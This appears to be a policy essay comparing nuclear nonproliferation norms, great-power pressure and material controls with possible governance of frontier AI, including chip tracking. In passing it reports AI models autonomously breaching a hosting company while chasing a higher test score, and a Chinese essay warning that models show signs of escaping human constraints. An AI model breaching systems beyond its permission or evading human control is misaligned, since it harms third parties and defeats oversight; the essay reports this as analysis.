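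Rublee, in *Nonproliferation Norms*, looks for the norm's influence in Japan, Egypt, Libya, Sweden and Germany, and distinguishes three ways it could have worked. Persuasion changes what a government wants. Under conformity, a government wants the same things as before, but acting on those wishes would be embarrassing or damaging. Under identification, it copies a country it admires. A persuaded government should hold back even when nobody is watching, but one that was only conforming may reconsider once the disapproval fades.

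American influence is the main rival explanation for nuclear restraint in Japan and Egypt. Arms Control Today's *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* reviews a book that uses both countries as examples of how the United States brought states into the NPT. American pressure could explain why they joined, while the bureaucracies and budgets that Rublee describes could explain why they later found it hard to leave. If so, the norm would be more useful for preserving restraint than for starting it.

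### Is the nuclear norm weakening?

NPT members normally meet every five years to review the treaty. In May 2026, after four weeks of talks in New York, they failed to agree on a final document, as they had in 2015 and 2022. Elbahtimy notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026) that this was the first time three conferences in a row had failed. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called the third failure "disastrous for this regime".

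The immediate cause of the document's failure was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States insisted on the sentence. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites under safeguards. The conference works by consensus, so one dispute was enough to block the document.

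The missing document is fairly weak evidence that the norm against acquiring the bomb is fading. Iran denied any nuclear weapons activity and complained about unfair treatment rather than claiming a right to nuclear weapons, which suggests it still thought the accusation was damaging. Delegations generally reaffirmed their support for the treaty. New weapons programmes or withdrawals from the treaty would be much stronger evidence.

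The treatment of disarmament is more worrying. The five recognised nuclear powers disagreed about much else, but they worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the final version no longer mentioned the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START, or a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned the nuclear powers that if they ignored their own promises, they should not assume that other states would keep theirs. A norm that restrains only the weaker states may lose legitimacy well before any state breaks it.

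A reference to human control over nuclear weapons also disappeared from the draft, although the United States and China had endorsed that principle in 2024. Even a norm that the leading powers accept can be hard to get into an agreed text.

### What is missing in AI

There has been no AI catastrophe comparable to Hiroshima. In 2023, Robichaud compared the state of AI to nuclear science in the 1930s, when a few scientists could see the potential for harm but nobody knew what form it might take. There have been alarms since then. In 2026, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, while autonomously trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused its training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety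 slowdown* (2026).

The breach alarmed people in the industry, but it produced nothing like the photographs from Hiroshima. Governments may also draw different lessons from the same events. In September 2026, the Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* described Beijing as dismissing American talk of human extinction as fearmongering and worrying more that people would use AI to tear society apart.

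AI also has large civilian benefits, which make it harder to stigmatise. The NPT let countries renounce the bomb and keep their reactors, but the same AI model may be able to help design both a medicine and a weapon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cites these benefits as one reason not to stop development. Countries that have had few of the benefits so far may be even less willing to accept limits. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"; Qing Yuan, 2026), an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, cites World Bank figures that a few developed countries have 87 percent of large AI models and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital. It also complains of export controls and exclusive clubs. Many governments could see a norm against building more powerful AI as another way to keep them behind.

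There is also no agreed line between acceptable and forbidden AI systems. The nuclear line is imperfect, since a country can legally enrich uranium until it is close to a bomb, but everyone knows what a nuclear weapon is. One candidate for prohibition in AI is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers this dangerous but points out that companies have used AI for parts of the work for years, so any line has to be drawn somewhere along a spectrum. Meanwhile, the Chinese developer Zhipu is advertising a goal close to what another company wants to forbid. It wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*.

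The nuclear norm applied to governments, whereas private companies build most frontier AI. This may not be a disadvantage, because companies compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". He has an obvious interest in believing in it, and a company is more likely to copy a rival's safety test than its decision to delay a product. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it closely resembles what Rublee calls conformity.

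### The norms now forming

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by AI company employees, is the clearest sign of a norm within the industry. It had 1,386 signers, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, so the signers are more than a fringe group, even if many of them do other jobs.

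According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the signers asked only for Washington's help in building tools that would let developers slow down if it ever became necessary. They did not call for an immediate slowdown or promise to refuse any work. Their stated reason was that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

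John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement partly to create common knowledge that coordination might be needed. This is a step towards a norm, because researchers who privately want to slow down learn that many of their rivals do too, and their rivals learn the same about them. Outsiders can also use the statement to press the companies. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to agree on a shared framework for pacing AI development.

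Anthropic has gone further than signing. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the file of numbers anyone would need to run it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

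The delay will probably have little direct effect on the arrival of dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They also cover Amodei's proposal that companies wait before using a new model to improve later ones, which Anthropic will try for 14 days at a time:

| Measure | Median estimated delay |
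|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using each new model in AI research | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively |

Lifland thinks the first estimate is slightly too low. All the estimates come from an uncertain model of how quickly AI will accelerate research, and those for waiting periods assume that the rule stays in force throughout. But the small effects make sense, because Anthropic's research continues while pretraining waits, and so does much of the progress. Gould and Bostock (2026) similarly argue in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that researchers can carry on during a waiting period with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

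The delay could matter more as an example, if other companies copy it. It is too early to tell whether they will, because Amodei announced it only at the end of November. The example also has limited reach. In his essay, Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A company that slows down only while it is ahead will stop slowing down when a rival catches up, which is when the race becomes most dangerous.

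The *Qiushi* essay, published two weeks before Amodei's, is the best sign that similar fears have reached official circles in China. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI could develop its own goals during an intelligence explosion and threaten human survival. Jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay may not represent a change in policy, and it does not call for slowing down. Officials in both countries could now cite a published warning from their own side, but not a commitment from either government.

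### What a norm could do without inspectors

A norm is most useful where others can already see the behavior. If a company released a model that readily helped people make biological weapons, outsiders would soon notice, and its customers and staff could punish it. A norm can also make secret projects harder, because they need many skilled people, some of whom may object, quit or tell a journalist. This effect would be weaker in a country that punishes leaks harshly, or once AI systems do most of the work.

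Norms can also lead to stricter rules. Robichaud advises against despair if the first rules for AI are weak, because the nuclear rules took three decades and several shocks to become strong. But there may not be three decades to strengthen the rules for AI. Anthropic's next model, for example, was due to begin training within weeks.

A norm cannot by itself reassure a developer that would slow down only if its rivals did. Even if every signer of the July statement were sincere, the race would continue, because none can see whether the others have slowed down. The nuclear norm had the same weakness. Iraq, Romania and North Korea carried out secret nuclear work while NPT members, and only about 140 states have accepted the wider inspections that the IAEA introduced in response.

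The waiting period is one norm that needs inspection, because a company would run its new model for research on its own computers, where outsiders couldn't tell whether it had waited 14 days or one. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. If its American rivals did the same, each company could be somewhat confident that the others were waiting. The norm would also help the evaluators, because staff who believed in it would be more likely to tell them about violations.

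No such arrangement exists between the United States and China. An official in either country who argued for slowing AI development would have to ask colleagues to trust, without proof, that the other government would slow down too.

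## Could great-power pressure secure compliance?

Great-power pressure could probably keep most smaller states compliant with an AI treaty if the United States and China applied it together. In nuclear affairs, such pressure has worked best on states that relied on a great power for protection or trade and had not yet invested much in a weapons programme. Many of the countries that might try to catch up in AI are in a similar position, but the United States and China, which lead in AI, are not.

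### Why two enemies policed the same treaty

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the NPT had to be both a grand bargain, in which most states willingly gave up the bomb in exchange for benefits, and a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else. Scholars have usually described it as one or the other.

Their model has two superpowers and many other states. Most of the others, like the states Kaplow describes, will renounce the bomb if they expect their neighbours to do the same. A few want it whatever anyone else does. If nobody stops those few, the willing majority may reconsider. Coercion takes a lot of resources, so the superpowers can sustain it only while most states comply voluntarily.

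The superpowers also have to act together. If one acted alone, it would bear the whole burden, and its rival could gain by helping the states it was trying to stop. Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement collusion because the two governments agreed to it in private, sometimes disguised it, and left other states worse off.

A calculation much simpler than their model shows what collusion requires. Let *B* be each superpower's yearly gain from a world without new nuclear states, *n* the number of resisters, and *c* the yearly cost of coercing each one, which the superpowers split equally. Each superpower could also break the deal by arming a favoured client, for a one-off gain of *G*. If it expects the deal to last *T* more years, it will keep its side when

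*G* < *T* × (*B* − *nc*/2).

Suppose *B* is 100, *c* is 20 and *T* is 10. With four resisters, each superpower gains a net 60 a year from coercion and would turn down any prize worth less than 600. With eight resisters, a prize of just over 200 would be enough to tempt it. With ten, its net gain is zero.

### How Washington and Moscow struck the deal

For years, both superpowers put strengthening their allies ahead of limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union helped China develop a bomb until 1959. The United States planned a Multilateral Force, a nuclear-armed fleet that several NATO countries would run together. Moscow feared this would bring West Germany closer to a bomb. Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers changed their minds because France and China became much more difficult allies as they acquired nuclear weapons.

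The negotiations were slow. According to the Wilson Center, East German and Polish objections blocked an early agreement. Poland's leader, Władysław Gomułka, accused the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, of caring more about stopping a Chinese bomb than a West German one. Moscow then insisted that any treaty ban multilateral nuclear forces.

The United States and the Soviet Union resolved the impasse with a bargain they worked out between 1964 and 1966. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) explains that the bargain preserved the existing arrangements in Europe and denied West Germany an independent nuclear force. The United States gave up the fleet, and the Soviet Union accepted that American weapons could stay on allied territory under American control. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), the Soviets thought this concession worthwhile to keep the bomb out of German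 hands. The NPT followed in 1968.

The two governments kept working together afterwards. War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War* describes shared intelligence, joint work on export rules and regular meetings, and notes that non-nuclear states complained of "superpower collusion". In 1977, for example, Soviet satellites spotted a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert. Moscow told Washington, and Western pressure led South Africa to close the site, although it later built six bombs. Coe and Vaynman compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the NPT or broke it. They found support for their theory and concluded that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced proliferation.

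The evidence that the superpowers colluded is strong, but their reasons are less clear. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, reviewing the theory in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), doubts that troublesome allies were the main reason. He gives more weight to West Germany and to the growth of the Soviet arsenal, which left both superpowers vulnerable and anxious to stabilise Europe.

Nuti also points out that both superpowers relaxed the rules when they had more urgent concerns. A Soviet diplomat said that the treaty was directed against West Germany, and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. Moscow did not criticise India's test in 1974. The United States objected to Pakistan's programme, but Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that Washington would "set that aside for the time being". A country that a great power needs can escape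 much of the pressure to comply. In AI, the same might be true of a country that makes essential chips or hosts a leading AI power's largest data centres.

Another reviewer in the forum, Julia Macdonald, asks how a theory built around two superpowers can explain a system that survived the collapse of one of them. One answer is that a lone superpower has to do all the enforcement itself but has no equal to undermine it. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* finds that great powers are most likely to stop the spread of nuclear weapons when one state dominates, and least likely when several compete, because buyers can then play suppliers off against each other. The treaty's survival therefore suggests that great powers do not always need to collude, but it does not show that their pressure is useless. AI today has two leading powers, so it looks more like the world that Coe and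 Vaynman modelled than like the 1990s.

### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

Sanctions have a poor record of stopping nuclear programmes. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) argues that their main achievement is deterring governments from starting one, which this record doesn't show. A sensible leader considers how Washington would react before starting a programme. If the country depends heavily on the United States, the leader may drop the idea, so no sanctions are imposed. The governments that go ahead are mostly those with little to lose, so the states that face sanctions are the least likely to change course because of them.

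Suppose 20 governments would start weapons programmes if nobody threatened them. Fifteen depend on the United States, and the threat of sanctions deters them. The United States sanctions the other five, and one of them stops. Sanctions then appear to work 20 percent of the time, but the policy has prevented or ended 16 of the 20 programmes.

Miller tested the argument on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions, and the histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes. The study relies on a change in American policy in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible and Washington began to impose them regularly. After that, countries that depended on the United States were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Nearly a dozen countries had started programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple had done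 so since, according to a Brown University profile of Miller (*Nicholas Miller*, about 2014).

Dependence on the United States may matter less than this suggests. Dependent countries often had American protection, and so less need for a bomb. Solingen also argues that countries that live by trade tend to avoid nuclear programmes anyway. Both reasons applied before the late 1970s too, so they can't easily explain the change. But West Germany, Italy and Japan all ratified the NPT in 1975 or 1976, so the treaty may explain some of the change that Miller attributes to sanctions.

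Threats can also stop a programme that has already begun. *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (Miller, 2014), a doctoral thesis, suggests from the cases of Taiwan and Pakistan that this happens when a dependent government has underestimated the chance of sanctions and then learns that the threat is real. The effect did not last in Pakistan, however.

A threat also works only if the target believes the penalty will be lifted once it complies, because a government that expects to be punished either way has no reason to give anything up. Miller (2019) warns that sanctions will lose their value unless relief is prompt and meaningful. The United States left its nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. One contributor to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable cites this as a sign of how tempting it is for presidents to abandon commitments made by their political opponents.

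### What protection did in South Korea

Great powers can also offer security guarantees, which are promises to defend another country. A country with such a guarantee has less need for its own bomb. South Korea's experience shows that this approach can work but can easily stop working.

In 1970 the United States told South Korea that it would withdraw about 20,000 of its roughly 60,000 troops. President Park Chung-hee faced a hostile North Korea and did not know how long the remaining Americans would stay. He began a secret weapons programme and arranged to buy the French plutonium plant. In June 1975 he said publicly that South Korea would build its own bomb if it lost American nuclear protection.

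American threats and promises ended South Korea's purchase from France in early 1976. That spring the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, warned that a bomb would put South Korea's whole relationship with the United States in question. The threats were powerful because South Korea relied on the United States for so much, and the promise to keep American troops there addressed Park's reason for wanting a bomb.

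The reassurance faded in 1977, when Carter planned to withdraw all American ground troops and South Korean ministers began to mention the nuclear option again. Carter suspended the plan in 1979. Hal Brands, another reviewer in the same forum, wonders how much of the credit in countries like South Korea belongs to the guarantee and how much to the American forces behind it. The timing suggests the forces mattered a great deal, since the formal defence treaty stayed in place throughout.

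President Yoon Suk-yeol revived the issue in 2023 when he spoke of South Korea's ability to build nuclear weapons. A few months later, in the Washington Declaration, the United States promised closer consultation on nuclear planning and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. More than fifty years after Park began his programme, the United States still had to persuade South Korea that it did not need a bomb.

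### Does this kind of pressure still exist?

American opinion on allied nuclear weapons has become less settled. CSIS's 2026 study *Friendly Proliferation* is based on interviews with 42 experts at American think tanks and universities about the idea that Washington might permit or help some allies to get the bomb. Forty said that people in their circles often discussed it. Nineteen thought that views of it had become more positive over the past five or ten years, while 21 opposed the idea.

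The interviews are weak evidence about what the government would do, because officials and nuclear specialists remained overwhelmingly opposed. Elbridge Colby had been more open to the idea when he worked at think tanks, but after joining the Pentagon he said that the United States would "strenuously oppose" proliferation. Still, if Miller is right that sanctions deter mainly through what governments expect, an ally that thinks Washington might forgive it has less reason to hold back, even if Washington would in fact punish it.

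Cooperation between the great powers has declined much more. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (January 2026) describes how Russia helped negotiate the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and backed UN sanctions on North Korea. Russia's support weakened after the United States left the Iran agreement, and largely collapsed after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia now relies on weapons from Iran and North Korea. China has called for sanctions relief for North Korea since 2018, signed a 25-year cooperation plan with Iran in 2021, and more than doubled its imports of Iranian oil from pre-2020 levels.

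The brief argues that all three powers would still benefit from working together, since more nuclear states would threaten each of them. That is probably true, but they had the same interest while their cooperation was breaking down. A power can value a useful partner more than the common interest in enforcement, as happened with Pakistan.

The five recognised nuclear powers still collude to some extent, as they did when they weakened the disarmament text at the 2026 NPT conference. They apparently find it easier to protect their own position than to police other states. An AI treaty could therefore rely on each great power to put some pressure on its own dependants, but not on the United States and China to jointly pressure a state that one of them needed.

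### What could the AI leaders withhold?

The United States and China each control things that other countries want, though not the same things:

| What a leader could withhold | Who would feel it most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips (mainly the United States) | Countries building large data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates | Rival suppliers may fill the gap |
| Cloud services and access to models (both) | Countries without strong models of their own | Users can switch to the other leader's models |
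| Markets and raw materials (both) | Exporters such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands | The leader also loses trade |
| Military protection (mainly the United States) | American allies in Europe and East Asia | It has little hold over India or France |

American policymakers have considered using chips in this way for some time. When the Trump administration was replacing earlier export rules, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended sorting countries into tiers, treating partners such as India, Israel and Poland better than before, and using access to chips as leverage.

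The United States has also shown that it can cut off access to a model within days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the most powerful model in the world, on a Tuesday in June 2026. By Friday it was offline, as Schneider (2026) recounts in *Emergency Pod*, because the Commerce Department had restricted foreign access to it, even for Canadians. The department was apparently concerned that users could get around the model's safeguards.

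This was a poor example of how to enforce a treaty, because Canada had broken no agreement. A threat gives a country a reason to comply only if it can avoid the punishment by complying. If Washington cuts off friends and violators alike, its friends will conclude that they need their own AI models.

Miller's findings suggest that Britain, Canada and Japan would probably not defy a treaty that Washington took seriously, because they rely on the United States for both protection and chips. A Gulf state that hoped to host large data centres would also be vulnerable to American pressure. India has no American security guarantee to lose and France has its own nuclear weapons, so although both would miss American chips, they have less to lose than most countries. They are also among the most likely holdouts. Threats would work better if they came before a country had built an AI industry that would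 object.

### Can a guarantee replace a technology that people want for growth?

Security guarantees can replace nuclear weapons fairly well because the main purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter attack, and an ally's weapons can do that too. AI has many other uses that a security guarantee can't replace. For example, an American promise to defend Japan doesn't make Japanese factories or hospitals more productive.

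A leading country would therefore have to offer both protection against attack and access to its AI. For most purposes, access is a reasonable substitute for ownership. A hospital can use a model to read scans without owning the model, and most countries already rely on foreign aircraft and software.

But access doesn't give a country everything it wants from having its own AI. The profits go abroad, the supplier may be able to see sensitive data, and the service can disappear, as it did in June. Civilian nuclear power has the same problem. The IAEA runs a bank of reactor fuel so that countries don't have to enrich their own uranium, but many still refuse to give up the right to enrich it.

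A leader could make access more dependable by installing its models on computers in the other country, but that country might then copy the model or use the computers for something else. Making access more secure therefore brings it closer to possession. The United States could make its promise to defend South Korea more believable by stationing troops there, without bringing South Korea any closer to a bomb. No equally convincing pledge is available for AI, so guarantees will probably persuade fewer countries.

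### Would the United States and China collude?

In 1968 the superpowers agreed to restrain other countries while continuing to race each other. McDonnell compares the NPT deal with two failures: President Dwight Eisenhower's 1955 proposal that each side fly over the other's territory, and a pause in nuclear testing that collapsed in 1961. He concludes that rivals are more likely to cooperate when neither expects to gain on the other, when leaders take a long view, and when cheating is hard to hide. He draws on only three cases, but these conditions fit the calculation above. The prospect of pulling ahead raises *G*, a short horizon lowers *T*, and being able to cheat in secret also raises *G*, because the cheater benefits for longer before the other side responds.

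For AI, the first condition is only partly met. The two leading powers would give up little by working together to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists or unstable governments. But both want other countries to adopt their technology, and each new customer brings revenue and influence. This looks more like the late 1950s than 1968. In the late 1950s, the superpowers were still sharing nuclear technology with their allies and had not yet learned how much trouble a newly armed ally could cause.

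The second condition is probably the hardest to meet. In the earlier example with four resisters, each superpower would turn down a prize of up to 600 if it expected the deal to last ten years, but only up to 120 if it expected the race to be decided in two. Many people at the leading AI companies expect very rapid progress, and a government that believes them has less reason to value a long partnership.

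Fear of a common danger could make up for some of this. Concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's September meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The Center for American Progress argued at the time that the dialogue would need mutual self-interest but not trust. The history of the NPT supports this, since Washington and Moscow made their deal without trusting each other.

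China may not find that history reassuring. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a columnist recalls telling someone in Beijing how the United States and the Soviet Union built nuclear cooperation after the Cuban missile crisis. The person replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is one remark in an opinion column, but an official in Beijing might understandably think the same way.

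If the two did collude, the most likely result would be something like NPT+, in which they held other countries back but kept racing each other. The states they coerced would resent it more than most NPT members did, because they would be giving up economic growth as well as a weapon. More states would therefore resist, and Coe and Vaynman's arrangement becomes too burdensome to sustain when many do.

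### Pressure on China

No outside power can make the United States or China comply, but one of them might pressure the other. Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that the United States do this. They wrote in October, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development. They reason that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual agreement. The obvious target is trade in advanced chips, because China's AI companies want more of them than they can get.

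The pressure is meant to make refusing a deal worse for China than accepting one. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 and losing it nothing, and that a deal would give the United States 80 and China 20. The race has a 20 percent chance of ending in a disaster that leaves both with nothing, and otherwise China has a 30 percent chance of winning. Racing is then worth 24 to China (0.8 × 30), so it refuses the deal. If throttling cuts its chance of winning to 10 percent, racing is worth only 8, and it should accept.

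The United States must also still want the deal once its threat has worked. Racing against a throttled China is worth 72 to Washington, so it still prefers the deal, which is worth 80. Without the risk of disaster, racing would be worth 90, and Washington would do better to keep throttling China and win. China would have good reason to suspect that Washington would do so. The threat can therefore produce an agreement only if Beijing believes that Washington also fears a disaster from racing.

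The example also shows that a threat may be unnecessary. A deal that gave China 25 and the United States 75 would be better for both than an unthrottled race, which is worth 24 to China and 56 to the United States. Here the threat mainly gets Washington better terms. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) had earlier proposed a friendlier approach, in which both governments would back a single leading laboratory. But generous terms would require Washington to give up part of its lead, which the Trump administration has shown no wish to do.

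Recent American policy makes a threat to stop selling chips less believable, because the government may be about to sell more of them. In August 2025 the administration let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of advanced AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and by December it had approved a more capable chip, as Bauerle Danzman (2026) describes in *A Strategy of Extraction*. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argued that fear of disrupted trade was already shaping American controls. On 2 December 2026 Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* still described a choice between making deals with China and enforcing controls strictly, but said a middle path was more likely than either.

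Restricting trade more widely would hurt China more, but it would also hurt the United States. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, estimates that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost more than $1 trillion in lost American sales over a decade. China can also retaliate. In November it extended a pause on its export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, but kept the option of responding if new American chip rules hurt its interests, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

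Pressure might also have ruined the talks. In July, analysts quoted in *Will Donald Trump's China squeeze for summit leverage actually work?* (Yang, 2026) warned that new technology curbs and tariffs could sour the coming summit. Xi still came to Washington in September and agreed to the dialogue. The two governments can evidently negotiate under pressure, but the pressure has not yet produced any limit on AI.

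The most serious problem is that China is a poor target for this kind of threat. The countries that Miller found to be deterred depended on the United States and had not started a programme. China already has one of the two most advanced AI programmes in the world and does not rely on American protection. It still needs some foreign technology, but Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that tighter controls strengthen its drive to develop AI, because that drive comes from its dependence. If so, the threat is most useful before Washington carries it out, because each round of controls gives Beijing another reason to make itself less vulnerable to the next.

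## Can chip controls do what controls on nuclear material did?

Chip controls could do part of what controls on nuclear material did, as long as a handful of companies make nearly all the world's advanced AI chips. They could keep most countries from training frontier models and help rivals check the size of each other's data centres. They would be much less reliable at keeping chips from a rich state determined to get them, and would reveal little about the work inside a permitted data centre.

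### Why nuclear material is a chokepoint

A chokepoint is an input that a project needs and few suppliers can provide. For a nuclear weapon, that input is highly enriched uranium or plutonium. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), getting this material is the hardest step in making a bomb, while designing and assembling the weapon is relatively simple.

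Uranium ore is fairly common, but only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and a weapon typically needs about 90 percent. The isotopes are chemically identical and differ in mass by about 1 percent, so an enrichment plant has to pass uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges, each separating the isotopes only slightly. Plutonium forms inside reactors, but a state has to extract it from intensely radioactive spent fuel.

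The IAEA calls roughly the amount of material from which a state could make one bomb a "significant quantity": 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium. Producing the 25 kg from natural uranium would take about six tonnes of uranium and a year of running about 6,000 of the early centrifuges that Iran installed. A centrifuge plant can look like an ordinary factory from outside, but it needs unusual equipment, and buying that equipment can reveal the project.

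Nuclear inspectors can work much like auditors because nuclear material can be counted. Each state reports how much material it has and where. Inspectors then count and weigh containers, seal them, install cameras and test random samples. Baker finds that no state has tried to divert a significant quantity from a plant under comprehensive safeguards. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all used plants they had not declared.

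Nuclear accounting is less exact than its reputation suggests. If a large plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, could go missing within the margin of error. Enriching uranium for a power reactor also takes about two-thirds of the effort needed to enrich it for a weapon.

### From India's test to the Khan network

The NPT forbids its members to supply non-nuclear states with nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to make it, unless the material will be under safeguards. The treaty does not list the equipment, so a group of suppliers called the Zangger Committee began working on a list in 1971 and published it in 1974. It became known as the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers the requirement for safeguards.

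In May 1974 India exposed a gap in the existing controls by exploding a device made with plutonium extracted from a research reactor's fuel. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States had supplied heavy water to run it, both in return for promises of peaceful use.

Seven supplier states met in London the following year and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They included the Soviet Union and France, which sold nuclear plants but was outside the NPT. Their guidelines, published in 1978, urged restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. The group did not meet again until 1991, after the Gulf War exposed how much industrial equipment Iraq had bought for its weapons programme. In 1992 the members added such dual-use goods to their controls. They also agreed to sell items on the trigger list to non-nuclear states only if those states had put all their nuclear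 activities under safeguards. In 2008 they exempted India from this condition, at Washington's urging.

The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan found a way around these controls. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a European enrichment company, and copied Urenco's centrifuge designs and the names of its suppliers. Pakistan could not buy a complete enrichment plant, so it bought parts, some of them not on any control list, from many companies. Khan later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. His network arranged for centrifuge parts to be made in Malaysia and shipped them through Dubai, until Western governments intercepted a cargo bound for Libya in 2003.

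Khan's network shows that supplier controls on equipment leak, but also that a leak does not necessarily defeat their purpose. Pakistan took about a decade to produce weapons-grade uranium even with stolen designs, and Libya paid for a plant but never got a working one. Building and running thousands of centrifuges remained difficult even after the knowledge had spread.

### Who makes AI chips

Advanced AI chips depend on fewer suppliers than nuclear equipment does. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, report that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making AI chips have only one supplier.

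| Stage | Main companies | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia and AMD (United States); Google and Amazon, which design their own chips; Huawei (China) | Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics chips in the early 2020s |
| Lithography (printing the circuits) | ASML (Netherlands) | The only seller of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), followed by Samsung (South Korea) | TSMC had about 90 percent of advanced contract production in 2020 |
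| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Three companies make nearly all of it |

The market shares are several years old, and Nvidia's has probably fallen as Google and Amazon have used more of their own chips. This shift has limited importance for chip controls, because Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all depend on TSMC. In late 2026 TSMC still made the majority of the most advanced chips, and ASML was still the only company selling the machines TSMC needed to make them.

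A treaty should therefore start counting chips at the factory. More companies are designing chips, but nearly all of those chips are made in the same few plants. A secret factory anywhere near the state of the art would also be extremely hard to build. Sastry and colleagues note that extreme ultraviolet lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and ASML sells only a few dozen a year.

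Sastry and colleagues compare training an AI model to enriching uranium, with a data centre as the enrichment plant and each chip as a centrifuge. Chips are more like centrifuges than like uranium, since training does not use them up. This makes the nuclear record less encouraging for chip controls, because A. Q. Khan's network got around the controls on centrifuges, while the accounting of declared uranium and plutonium has worked well. But the network had centrifuge parts made in a Malaysian workshop, and nobody can make an advanced AI chip that way.

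### Counting and locating chips

Governments could track chips through an international registry. Each chip would get an identity that is hard to forge, and its maker, sellers and owners would report every transfer. Inspectors could then visit data centres and check the chips there against the registry.

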